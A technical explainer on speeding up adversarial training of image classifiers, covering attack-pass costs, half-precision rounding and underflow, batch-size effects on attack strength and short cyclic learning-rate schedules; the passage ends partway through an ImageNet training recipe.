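# Systems engineering for adversarial training: mixed precision, large batches and parallel attack generation

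## Why is adversarial training slow on modern hardware?

Adversarial training makes a machine learning model, most often an image classifier, more resistant to inputs altered to fool it. Throughout training, an attack slightly changes the training examples in whatever way most raises the model's error, and the model learns from the changed examples instead of the originals. Researchers have used the method since 2014, and in its present form since 2017. Better attacks have defeated many rival defences in that time, but adversarial training has remained effective. However, it is slow. In one widely quoted comparison, a network took 45 hours to train this way and under 4 hours to train normally.

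Adversarial training addresses a weakness reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A classifier that does well on ordinary images can fail on adversarial examples, which are altered copies that look the same to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed this to neural networks behaving, over a small region, roughly like a weighted sum of their input pixels. Suppose the image has n pixels, the weights have average size m, and an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that its weight favours. The sum then moves by εmn. Each shift can be too small to see, but n runs into the thousands, so the total is enough to change the answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misread 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with shifts of a quarter of the brightness range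 that left them readable to people. After training on altered digits, the same kind of network misread 17.9%.

### The objective and the attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how far the prediction for an input x falls from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same task with an opponent inside it:

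$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change to the input, and the condition under the max means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation limit. For small colour photographs the usual limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging permitted change to each example, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average damage from those changes low.

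No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attacks climb the loss by following its gradient. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of the full permitted size in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

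For a simple linear classifier this step is the worst possible perturbation. A deep network's loss surface curves, though, and a direction that was right at the start can be wrong by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) therefore takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big), \qquad t = 0, \dots, K-1$$

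The symbol Π stands for projection, which here means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255, starting from a random point within that limit.

Once the attack ends, the training program treats the final x as an ordinary training example and updates the weights on it. Danskin's theorem supports this approach because, at a true maximum of the inner problem, the ordinary weight gradient gives a downhill direction for the min-max objective. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

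### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each score under attack is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may cause more errors.

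PGD can also fail when the model is not robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when the model is very confident. With a zero gradient, PGD cannot improve its attack, so the model appears robust. Training with half-precision numbers makes rounding a concern again. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that avoids the rounding problem. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

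Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from published defences. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure, and in one case it fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which used standard adversarial training, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. That three-point drop is still larger than many of the differences between fast and slow training methods, so a gap of a point or two under PGD alone is weak evidence that one method is better.

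### Counting the passes

Training processes the data in batches of perhaps 128 or 256 examples, which a graphics processor (GPU) handles together. One trip through the whole training set is an epoch. For each batch, the GPU runs forward through the network's layers to compute the loss, then backward through them to compute gradients. This forward and backward pair is an update pass if the gradients are used to change the weights, and an attack pass if they are used to change the input.

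Standard training needs one update pass per batch. PGD-K training needs K attack passes before the update pass, or K + 1 in total. With K = 10, a common setting, that makes 11 passes per batch. Some papers leave out the update pass and give the multiple as K, which understates the count by about 2% at K = 40 and by half at K = 1. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) includes the update pass and reports twice as many backward computations as standard training for FGSM, three times as many for PGD-2 and four times as many for PGD-3.

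Adversarial training took 45.22 hours, compared with 3.88 hours for standard training, on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a network of about 46 million weights. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025) quote these figures in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*. The figures come from *You Only Propagate Once* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who timed several values of K on GTX 1080 Ti GPUs.

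| Training | Passes per batch | Minutes | Multiple of standard time | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 233 | 1.0 | 0.00% |
| PGD-3 | 4 | 1,134 | 4.9 | 39.18% |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 1,574 | 6.8 | 43.85% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 2,713 | 11.6 | 47.04% |

The prediction of 11 is close to the measured 11.6, though the match is partly luck. Between PGD-3 and PGD-10, each extra attack step adds about 226 minutes, close to the 233 minutes of the standard run, as expected from the count. But extending the line back to zero attack steps gives about 457 minutes, roughly double the standard run. Zhang and colleagues report 105 epochs for the PGD runs but no number for the standard run, so a difference in schedule may explain the gap.

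On other setups, adversarial training with K attack steps takes well under K + 1 times as long as standard training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a small MNIST network on an RTX 3090 and found that an epoch takes about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds. Each attack step therefore adds about half the time of a standard epoch, and PGD-10 takes about 6 times as long as standard training. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds per standard epoch and 123.85 seconds per PGD-20 epoch for a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D, a factor of 6.4 rather than the 21 predicted by counting passes.

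Part of the explanation is probably that an attack pass needs gradients only for the input, so software that skips the weight gradients saves perhaps a third of the work. A standard epoch also includes work that attack steps do not repeat, such as loading data and applying the update. When this work takes a large share of the time, the multiple is smaller because the baseline is already slow. K + 1 is a reasonable estimate of the multiple for a large network on a busy GPU, but an overestimate for many smaller jobs.

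Newer chips speed up attack passes and update passes alike, so they do little to reduce the share of time spent on attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed the adversarial fine-tuning of three object detectors on an H100, a data-centre GPU far faster than a GTX 1080 Ti. Generating the attack still took 85–99% of each batch's time.

### What can run in parallel and what cannot

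GPUs are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Adversarial training suits them in one respect, because the inner maximisation is a separate problem for every example. A GPU can attack all the images in a batch of 256 together, and several GPUs can divide the batch between them. Multi-GPU training usually uses data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a share of the batch, and the GPUs average their weight gradients before the update. The GPUs don't need to exchange data during the attack steps.

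The steps of one attack must run in order, even with more GPUs, because each step starts from the image the previous step produced. Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, call PGD "an inherently sequential process" for this reason, and Johnson and Rim make the same point seven years later. In the standard form of the method, the weight update also has to wait for the finished attack, and the next batch's attack has to wait for the updated weights.

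The result is a very long chain. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at the batch size of 256 that Zhang and colleagues used, an epoch contains 196 updates and 105 epochs contain 20,580. With 11 passes for each update, the PGD-10 run comes to some 226,000 passes, each of which has to wait for the one before. Spread over 2,713 minutes, that is about 0.7 seconds per pass. In symbols, the total time is roughly

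$$T \approx U\,(K\,t_{\text{attack}} + t_{\text{update}}) + T_{\text{wait}}, \qquad U = \text{epochs} \times \frac{\text{training examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

where U is the number of updates and each t is the time for one pass. Engineering can reduce the time per pass, the number of passes in the chain, and the time that hardware spends waiting.

The time per pass depends on the size of the network, the speed of the arithmetic and the number of examples each GPU handles. Half-precision arithmetic and data parallelism both shorten it, but only down to a minimum. Zhan and colleagues point out that every attack has fixed overheads, such as launching operations on the GPU and allocating memory, which do not shrink with the amount of data. Data parallelism also leaves the total number of GPU-hours about the same. Four GPUs running for ten hours use 40 GPU-hours, as does one GPU running for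 forty.

Training needs fewer passes with fewer epochs, larger batches (fewer updates per epoch) or a smaller K. Reducing K is the most obvious way to save time and the riskiest, because it weakens the attack that the model learns from. In the table above, going from ten steps to three cuts the time by 58% but lowers robust accuracy by nearly eight points. How far K can fall varies. On MNIST, Bhat and colleagues found that eight steps gave the same robustness as forty, about 90%, whereas networks trained with four steps or fewer resisted attacks like those in training but failed against stronger ones. They made the steps larger as they used fewer of them, so that the attack could still cross the permitted region. With a different MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues got only 77.00% from ten-step training, compared with 96.56% from forty-step training.

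With K = 1, the minimum, an epoch takes about as much compute as two standard ones. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that this can work on CIFAR-10 if FGSM starts from a random point within the perturbation limit. The model reached 46.06% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack and 43.21% under AutoAttack, less than a point below the model of Mądry and colleagues. Without the random start, or with a step twice the limit, robust accuracy was 0.00%. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting: the model becomes robust to the single-step attack it trains on but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

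Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of full passes in another way. A perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so their method, YOPO, computes the gradient through the rest of the network once, holds it fixed, and takes several attack steps through the first layer alone. One version trained the WideResNet in 476 minutes and reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above PGD-10 training, in less than a fifth of the time. Training for 40 epochs instead of PGD's 105 accounts for a factor of 2.6 in the speedup, and faster epochs account for a factor of about 2.2.

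The rest of the slowdown comes from waiting. In the standard method, the weights stay frozen while the attack runs, and the attack for the next batch cannot begin until the update is done. Bhat and colleagues estimated that an eight-step attack takes about eight times as long as training on the batch it produces. At that ratio, if one GPU generated the attacks and another did the updates in strict alternation, the second would be idle about eight-ninths of the time. Generating attacks ahead of the update removes much of this idle time, but the model then trains on examples aimed at a slightly older version of itself.

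## Does half-precision arithmetic help, and does it weaken the attack?

Attack passes and update passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do faster when the numbers have fewer bits. Doing most of this arithmetic in 16 bits instead of 32 shortens every pass without changing the number of attack steps or weight updates. In adversarial training on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, the switch cut training time by 17% for one method and 26% for another. Using 16 bits also increases rounding errors. An attack relies on small gradients and small changes to pixels, and the hardware can round either to zero.

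### Number formats and tensor cores

A floating-point number is stored in a binary form of scientific notation. The exponent bits set the range of sizes the format can express, and the fraction bits set how finely it divides that range.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest positive value | Gap between neighbours from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1/16,777,216 |
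| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1/2,048 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1/256 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.002 | 1/16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.000015 | 1/8 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 is eight times as precise, while BF16 covers nearly the same range as FP32. According to *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), BF16 began as a storage format for reducing the data sent between machines. FP8, for which the Open Compute Project published a specification in 2023, uses half as many bits. It is too coarse for an attacked image, because even in the finer of its two formats, the gaps between adjacent values reach about twice the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Adversarial training that uses FP8 would therefore have to keep the input in a finer format.

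Most of the speed comes from tensor cores, units introduced in NVIDIA's Volta GPUs that multiply small matrices in one operation. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) explains that they multiply FP16 matrices and add up the products in either FP16 or FP32. Adding in FP32 reduces the rounding error that builds up over thousands of additions. *Optimization of Deep Learning Model for Denoising Dose Profiles in Proton Therapy* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software uses tensor cores only when the number of channels in a layer is a multiple of 8. The paper's original network had blocks of 12 channels, so it gained nothing from them.

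### Master weights and loss scaling

Micikevicius and colleagues published the standard recipe for mixed precision in 2017. The forward and backward passes run mostly in 16-bit floating point (FP16), while the program applies updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights. FP16 values near 0.6 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.6 rounds back to 0.6, even if the update is repeated a thousand times. In the 32-bit copy, the updates accumulate correctly. *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) gives batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network, as an example of an operation that stays in 32 bits throughout.

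FP16 has a further problem with gradients, many of which are smaller than its smallest positive value. Rounding such a number to zero is called underflow. The usual remedy is loss scaling, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) sets out in three steps:

1. Multiply the loss by a large factor S before the backward pass.
2. Run the backward pass, in which every gradient comes out S times larger and so stays within FP16's range.
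3. Divide the weight gradients by S before the update.

If S is too large, gradients overflow to infinity. Current software adjusts S automatically, lowering it after an overflow and raising it after a run of steps without one. In 2019, *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* described loss scaling as an extra setting to tune, but by 2025 it usually took a few lines of code. It can still be essential. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates a network in which every first-layer gradient underflows without scaling, and some remain zero until S reaches 2²⁸. The input gradient used in an attack comes from the same end of the network.

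BF16 needs no loss scaling because of its wide range, but it rounds more coarsely, and constants chosen for 32-bit arithmetic may need to change. *ParaGAN* (2024), a system for training image generators, needed a larger value of the constant that the Adam optimiser adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

In ordinary training, half-precision arithmetic reduces accuracy little, if at all. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, cites results comparable to 32-bit training in image classification, object detection, speech recognition, translation and several other tasks, none of which involves an attack.

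### How much time it saves

Wong and colleagues timed adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in both precisions, using four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They tested their FGSM training with a random start, run in three phases with different image sizes, and "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. The "free" method trains on each batch several times in a row (four here) and takes the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass.

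| Run | 32-bit (hours) | Mixed precision (hours) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, phase 1 (6 epochs) | 2.27 | 2.01 | 11% |
| FGSM, phase 2 (6 epochs) | 6.60 | 5.34 | 19% |
| FGSM, phase 3 (3 epochs) | 5.72 | 4.80 | 16% |
| FGSM, total | 14.59 | 12.14 | 17% |
| "Free" training | 52.20 | 38.76 | 26% |

Mixed precision speeds up FGSM training by a factor of 1.20 and free training by a factor of 1.35, which saves about 10 and 54 GPU-hours respectively on four GPUs. The paper's headline comparison of 12 hours with 50 is between mixed-precision FGSM and 32-bit free training, a ratio of 4.3. When both methods use mixed precision, the ratio is 3.2.

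The hardware's peak rates suggest a much larger gain. NVIDIA rates the tensor cores of an RTX 2080 Ti at about four times the speed of its ordinary 32-bit units when the products are added up in FP32, and at about eight times when they are added up in FP16. But tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication. If a fraction f of the original time goes four times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is

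$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/4}$$

A speedup of 1.20 corresponds to f = 22%, and 1.35 to f = 34%. The true share of matrix multiplication is probably larger, since tensor cores rarely reach their peak rate, but these figures show how much of the run the faster arithmetic did not speed up. The rest of the run includes converting between formats, exchanging gradients between GPUs, loading images, and operations such as batch normalisation that are limited mainly by memory speed.

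Image loading may explain part of the difference between the two methods. FGSM training makes two passes for each batch it loads, and free training makes four, so free training spends a larger share of its time on arithmetic. Phase 1 of the FGSM run used the smallest images and gained least, and in mixed precision the machine had to read, decode and resize about 1,060 of them a second. Phase 3 doesn't fit the pattern, because it gained less than phase 2. If the explanation is right, PGD-10, which makes 11 passes for each batch it loads, should gain more than either method.

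Recent measurements come from ordinary training. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) cites a speedup of up to 2.5 over FP32 on the A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020, and the proton therapy paper cites 1.5 to 2 on GPUs with tensor cores. The speedup depends on which 32-bit mode is the baseline. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have also offered TF32, which accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 10 fraction bits before multiplying. The gain over TF32 can be small. *Mixed Precision Training of Neural ODEs* (2025), which trained networks that define differential equations, found only a "modest speedup" from FP16 and BF16, but these formats saved almost half the memory with one of its two solvers and a quarter with the other. A lab whose software already uses TF32 should therefore expect a smaller speedup than the cited 1.5 to 2.5, though the freed memory may allow a larger network or batch.

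### Gradients that round to zero

Training software normally averages the loss over a batch of N examples, which divides every input gradient by N. In FP16, this can determine whether a pixel takes part in the attack, for example when its gradient would be 10⁻⁵ if its image were alone in the batch.

- With N = 128, the gradient is 7.8 × 10⁻⁸. FP16 rounds this to its smallest positive value, 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The size is off by 24%, but a sign step uses only the sign, so the pixel moves exactly as it should.
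- With N = 512, the gradient is 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. This is less than half the smallest positive value, so it rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, and the pixel doesn't move.

For this pixel, the changeover comes at a batch size of about 336. The relevant N is the number of examples that one program averages over, so four GPUs that each average over 128 images divide by 128, even though the weight update uses 512 images. Splitting a large batch among GPUs avoids the extra underflow that the same batch would cause on one GPU.

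Underflow can also reduce a whole image's gradient to zero, as Croce and Hein found with very confident models. Let Δ be the gap between the model's two highest class scores, before the model turns them into probabilities. If the top class is correct, the gradient that reaches the runner-up's score is roughly e^(−Δ). Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that this gradient underflows at a gap of about 16.6 in half precision and 103 in single precision. Averaging the loss over N images lowers these thresholds by ln N, so the half-precision threshold is about 11.8 for a batch of 128 and 10.4 for a batch of 512.

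Adversarially trained models tend to have gaps between class scores that are below these levels. Yu and Xu found gaps below 10 in a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and its robust accuracy under PGD was nearly the same in 16, 32 and 64 bits. Another defence had gaps in the thousands, so its gradients would underflow even in 64 bits. For such models, they propose dividing the class scores by the gap, Δ, before computing the loss. This sets the gap to 1, close to where they found the rounding error smallest.

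Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a better scaling factor than 1 from a bound on the error. They assume an error of up to 2⁻¹⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic and 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the size of the gradient, so the 16-bit limit is 8,192 times larger. This is very cautious because floating-point rounding errors shrink with the number being rounded until it nears the bottom of the format's range.

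Wong and colleagues provide some evidence that underflow need not be serious. On CIFAR-10 they trained in FP16 with 32-bit master weights but without loss scaling, because they had seen no problems that required it. Their FGSM model still reached 46% robust accuracy, and a model trained with PGD-7 reached 50.69% under the same attack. But they report no 32-bit versions of these runs, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

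The attack pass is also easy to protect from underflow with loss scaling. Multiplying the loss by a positive factor S doesn't change the sign of any gradient component, so a sign step doesn't require dividing by S afterwards. Summing the loss over a batch of N examples instead of averaging it has the same effect as setting S = N. Underflow is rarely a problem in BF16.

### Steps that round away

BF16 can be too coarse to store the small pixel changes an attack makes. Between 0.5 and 1, the brighter half of the range, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/256 apart, so a PGD step of 1/255 is about one rounding unit. Starting from a brightness of 0.75, which is 192/256, that step moves the pixel to 193/256. A step of 0.4/255 is less than half a unit, so the result rounds back to 192/256, and the pixel never changes however many such steps the attack takes. FP16 is safer here because its units are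 eight times smaller.

Rounding can also push a perturbation past its limit. If a program clips a pixel to within 8/255 of the original and then stores it in BF16, the stored value can differ from the original by up to about 8.5/255. This makes little difference in training, but in an evaluation it lets the attack change pixels by up to about 6% more than the limit allows.

As with the weights, the solution is to keep the original image and the perturbation in 32 bits, do the stepping and clipping there, and give the network a 16-bit copy. The network still receives a rounded image, but small steps add up in the 32-bit version until they are large enough to change the 16-bit copy. This takes little memory, since a 224×224 colour image takes about 0.6 megabytes in 32 bits.

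### Does averaging the loss weaken attacks?

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured how attack strength changes with the number of images attacked together. They used four classifiers trained on ImageNet (InceptionV3, Xception, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and test images from ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images. They attacked the images in batches of 1 to 128, with one step or 32 steps of PGD. For each attack, they compared averaging the loss with summing it, and 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic. They averaged every result over five runs.

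With the averaged loss, larger batches weakened the attacks on all four models. The largest drop was in 32-bit arithmetic with PGD under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, which fooled InceptionV3 on 94.54% of images attacked one at a time but only 85.47% in batches of 128. Summing the loss instead of averaging it removed the drop. Batch size had less effect under the more common per-pixel limit. 16-bit attacks were weaker than 32-bit attacks at every batch size, but in large batches a 16-bit attack with the summed loss often beat a 32-bit attack with the averaged loss.

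Redgrave and Crum attribute the fall to vanishing gradients, since averaging shrinks each image's gradient as the batch grows. The difficulty is that neither type of attack uses the size of the gradient. Under the per-pixel limit the attack takes the gradient's sign, and under the Euclidean limit it divides the gradient g by its own length. In exact arithmetic, dividing by N changes neither:

$$\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{g}{N}\right) = \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \frac{g/N}{\|g/N\|_2} = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

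Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the fall either. All their batch sizes are powers of two, and dividing a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. Later multiplications and additions in the backward pass then round the same way, so averaging and summing should produce identical steps unless some number underflows. In 32-bit arithmetic, by the thresholds above, dividing by 128 would make a runner-up's gradient underflow only when Δ is between about 98 and 103, and ordinary classifiers rarely have gaps that large.

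A constant in the denominator is a more likely cause. The formulas in the paper contain none, but attack code often includes one to avoid dividing by zero. CleverHans, a widely used attack library, is an example. In the copy shown in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustML/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/utils.py*, the function that enforces the Euclidean limit replaces any length below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹². Suppose the code that normalises the gradient has a similar floor c:

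$$\text{step} = \alpha\,\frac{g/N}{\max\left(\|g\|_2/N,\; c\right)}$$

Once the averaged gradient is shorter than c, the step shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A floor of 10⁻¹² on the squared length would make c = 10⁻⁶. An image whose gradient has length 10⁻⁵ would then get a full step on its own but only 8% of one in a batch of 128. This would affect the images that the model classifies most confidently, which fits a fall of nine points rather than a total failure. Summing the loss would restore the full step, as Redgrave and Crum observed.

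This is an inference about their code, and it can't explain the smaller effect under the per-pixel limit, because a sign step has no denominator for a floor to change. Underflow could produce that effect in the 16-bit runs, but the effect in the 32-bit runs remains unexplained.

### Training and evaluating in low precision

Redgrave and Crum attacked fixed models and trained none, so their results do not show that large batches make a trained model less robust, though they warn that weaker attacks during training could have that effect. They also note that summing the loss is awkward in training because it multiplies the weight gradients by N, which disrupts settings such as the step size. PGD and FGSM training can easily avoid this problem because the attack passes are separate from the update pass, so the program can sum the loss for the attack and average it for the update. Free training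 gets both gradients from one pass, so it needs ordinary loss scaling, with the weight gradients divided by S afterwards.

In evaluation, a weakened attack inflates the reported robustness, and half precision weakens attacks on some models more than on the one Yu and Xu tested. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found 32-bit attacks "significantly stronger" than 16-bit ones, though it gives no figures. One possible reason is that CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by about 100 before comparing classes, which can produce large gaps between the scores.

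The attack should also use the same precision as the model it targets. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), attacks on speech recognition systems almost always succeeded when the system ran at the precision used to create them, but were weaker when it switched to another. The paper proposes switching precision at random as a defence, but an attacker who knew about this could design perturbations that work at every precision. A test that only changes the precision after the attack may therefore overstate robustness. Rounding can undermine even mathematical guarantees. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples within limits that verification software had certified as safe.

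Half precision can still make evaluation faster if the final attacks run in single (32-bit) precision. *Robust CLIP* (2024) attacked models that describe images and answer questions about them, starting with half-precision attacks and running single-precision ones only on the examples that survived. This took 40 minutes, compared with 5 hours 8 minutes for an earlier attack run entirely in single precision, and it lowered the models' scores more. The new procedure also tried more attacks on each image, so precision alone doesn't explain its greater strength.

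## How much time do cyclic learning rates and short schedules save?

Half-precision arithmetic speeds up each pass, and a better learning-rate schedule reduces the number of passes needed. Wong and colleagues used both to train a CIFAR-10 model with PGD-7 to 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. On the same hardware, the original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes, or about three and a half days. Training for fewer epochs accounts for a factor of about 20 in this 284-fold speedup, and even that overstates the schedule's contribution. Most of the rest probably comes from using a smaller network.

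### The cyclic schedule

The learning rate multiplies the gradient in each weight update, so it sets how far the weights move. A high rate gives fast progress early but keeps the weights from settling, so most schedules lower it later. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used a typical long schedule, with a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50.

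A cyclic schedule changes the rate gradually instead. In the version that Wong and colleagues describe, it rises in a straight line from zero to a peak λ over the first half of the N epochs, then falls in a straight line back to zero:

$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} 2\lambda\, t/N & 0 \le t \le N/2 \\ 2\lambda\,(1 - t/N) & N/2 < t \le N \end{cases}$$

η(t) is the learning rate after t epochs. With N = 10 and λ = 0.2, the rate rises by 0.04 per epoch to 0.2 after five epochs, then falls at the same pace. The schedule scales with N, so even a very short run reaches a high learning rate and then lowers it to let training settle.

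A learning-rate range test helps choose the peak rate by starting a trial run at a tiny rate and raising it steadily until the model stops learning properly. Wong and colleagues set the peak rate, λ, for each method as high as they could without making the training loss diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD but only 0.04 for "free" training.

Leslie Smith introduced cyclic schedules and the range test in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (2015), where the learning rate rose and fell several times in one run. Smith and Nicholay Topin later found that a single cycle could be enough. In *Exploring loss function topology with cyclical learning rates* (2017), one network reached 93% test accuracy in one cycle of 20,000 updates. They called such fast training at high rates super-convergence. *Super-Convergence* (2017) recommends ending the cycle slightly before the run ends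 and using very low rates for the remaining updates. Smith's *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018) gives an example in which 10,000 updates at rates of up to 3.0 replaced 80,000 updates that started at 0.1.

All of this work concerned ordinary training, as did DAWNBench, the Stanford University competition that made the technique popular. DAWNBench ranked entries by how quickly and how cheaply they could train an image classifier to a set accuracy (94% for CIFAR-10). In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, Howard (2018) reports that entries from his group, fast.ai, won both the speed and the cost rankings for CIFAR-10 training. Wong and colleagues took cyclic learning rates and mixed precision from the top entries and applied them to adversarial training.

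### Time to 45% robust accuracy

To find the shortest useful schedule, Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with each method for a range of schedule lengths N. Each run had its own complete learning rate cycle, and they averaged three runs per setting. They then picked the smallest N that reached 45% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. All runs used a ResNet-18, a batch size of 128 and one RTX 2080 Ti.

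| Method | Epochs | Passes over the training set | Weight updates | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 3,910 | 17.49 |
| "Free" training | 80 | 80 | 31,280 | 17.44 |
| FGSM with random start | 15 | 30 | 5,865 | 6.34 |

The passes and updates in the table are calculated from the epochs and the batch size. A pass over the training set takes about 13 seconds with all three methods, so the number of passes explains nearly all of the difference in time. PGD-7 needs the fewest weight updates, but each one takes eight passes over its batch. FGSM needs 50% more updates but only two passes for each, so it finishes first. Free training updates the weights on every pass but still needs 80 passes over the training set, so it takes about as long as PGD-7 even though its epochs are shorter.

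### Where the factor of 284 comes from

The original PGD-7 run lasted about 205 epochs of 1,456 seconds each, and the new one lasted 10 epochs of 105 seconds each:

$$\frac{4{,}966 \text{ min}}{17.5 \text{ min}} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{205}{10}}_{20.5} \times \underbrace{\frac{1{,}456}{105}}_{13.9}$$

The factor of 13.9 must come from the network, the numerical precision and the software rather than the schedule, because both runs take seven attack steps and Wong and colleagues timed both on their own hardware. On ImageNet, mixed precision made training 1.2 to 1.35 times as fast. If it did about the same here, the smaller network and the newer software account for a factor of 10 to 12. Similarly, the time for free training fell by a factor of 39, from 674 minutes to 17.4, while the number of epochs fell by a factor of only 2.6, from 205 to 80.

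The factor of 20.5 also overstates what the schedule saves, because it compares all 205 epochs of the old run with the shortest new run that reaches the threshold. When Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by epoch 200. Stopping near the peak would have halved the training time and produced a more robust model. The ten-epoch run is about ten times shorter than that early-stopped run, but its model is much less robust.

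A 45% threshold also doesn't show how much PGD-7 gains from longer training. With 40 epochs instead of 10, Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes. That was still 72 times as fast as the original run, though it cut the number of epochs only about fivefold. FGSM gained much less from extra training, reaching 46.06% after 30 epochs, which took 12.2 minutes. FGSM looks 2.8 times as fast as PGD-7 at reaching 45%, but its best run in this comparison falls about four points short of 50%, so their times to 50% can't be compared.

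### Fifteen epochs on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues borrowed another DAWNBench technique, progressive resizing, in which training starts on small images and moves to larger ones. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018) lists it first among the methods used to set a record with 128 GPUs for about $40. Progressive resizing works because a convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image of any size, so weights learned on small images remain useful on large ones. Small images also take less memory, so batches can be larger.

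The recipe has three phases:

1. Six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, at about 20 minutes per epoch.
2. Six epochs on images resized to 352 pixels, at about 53 minutes per epoch.
3. Three epochs on whole images, at about 96 minutes per epoch.

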